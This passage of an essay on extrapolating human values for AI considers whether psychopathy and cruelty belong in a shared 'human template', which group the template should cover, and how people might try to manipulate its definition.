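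Evolution might not settle the question either. Another commenter on Habryka's essay suggests that natural selection may keep psychopaths rare without eliminating them. They do well while they are rare because other people don't expect them, but when they become common, others learn to recognise and punish them. Selection keeps the numbers of men and women in balance in a similar way. If this is right, a lack of conscience is a product of selection rather than a defect. The template would then have to include both types of person, and the scientists would have to decide whose standards to use in correcting it.

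Ordinary cruelty causes more trouble for the species view than rare psychopaths do. Ruthenis suspects that a desire to be cruel is among the default human values. Another participant replied that people might have this desire by default and still reliably discard it on reflection. Both could be right. But if people generally kept the desire, an AI following the individual view might still find some who had given it up and count their objections, while an AI that extrapolated only the shared human template would make the mistake of keeping it on everyone's behalf.

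The template also has to belong to some group, and extraction does not require that group to be a species. Scientists could look for what all mammals share, which would include fear and the care of young, or for what all reasoning beings would share, which might include neither. They choose human beings because they want an answer that humans would recognise as their own. That is a good reason, but the choice still determines who is counted, and people who care about animals could fairly object to it.

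Human nature can change as well, though much more slowly than a population or its beliefs. If parents could edit their children's genes, the traits typical of the species would depend on when scientists measured them, so the template would need a date too. In the meantime, people who wanted to influence the result would try to change the definition of a normal human. For example, a government that could not outnumber its rivals could try to appoint the scientists who choose which brains to study.
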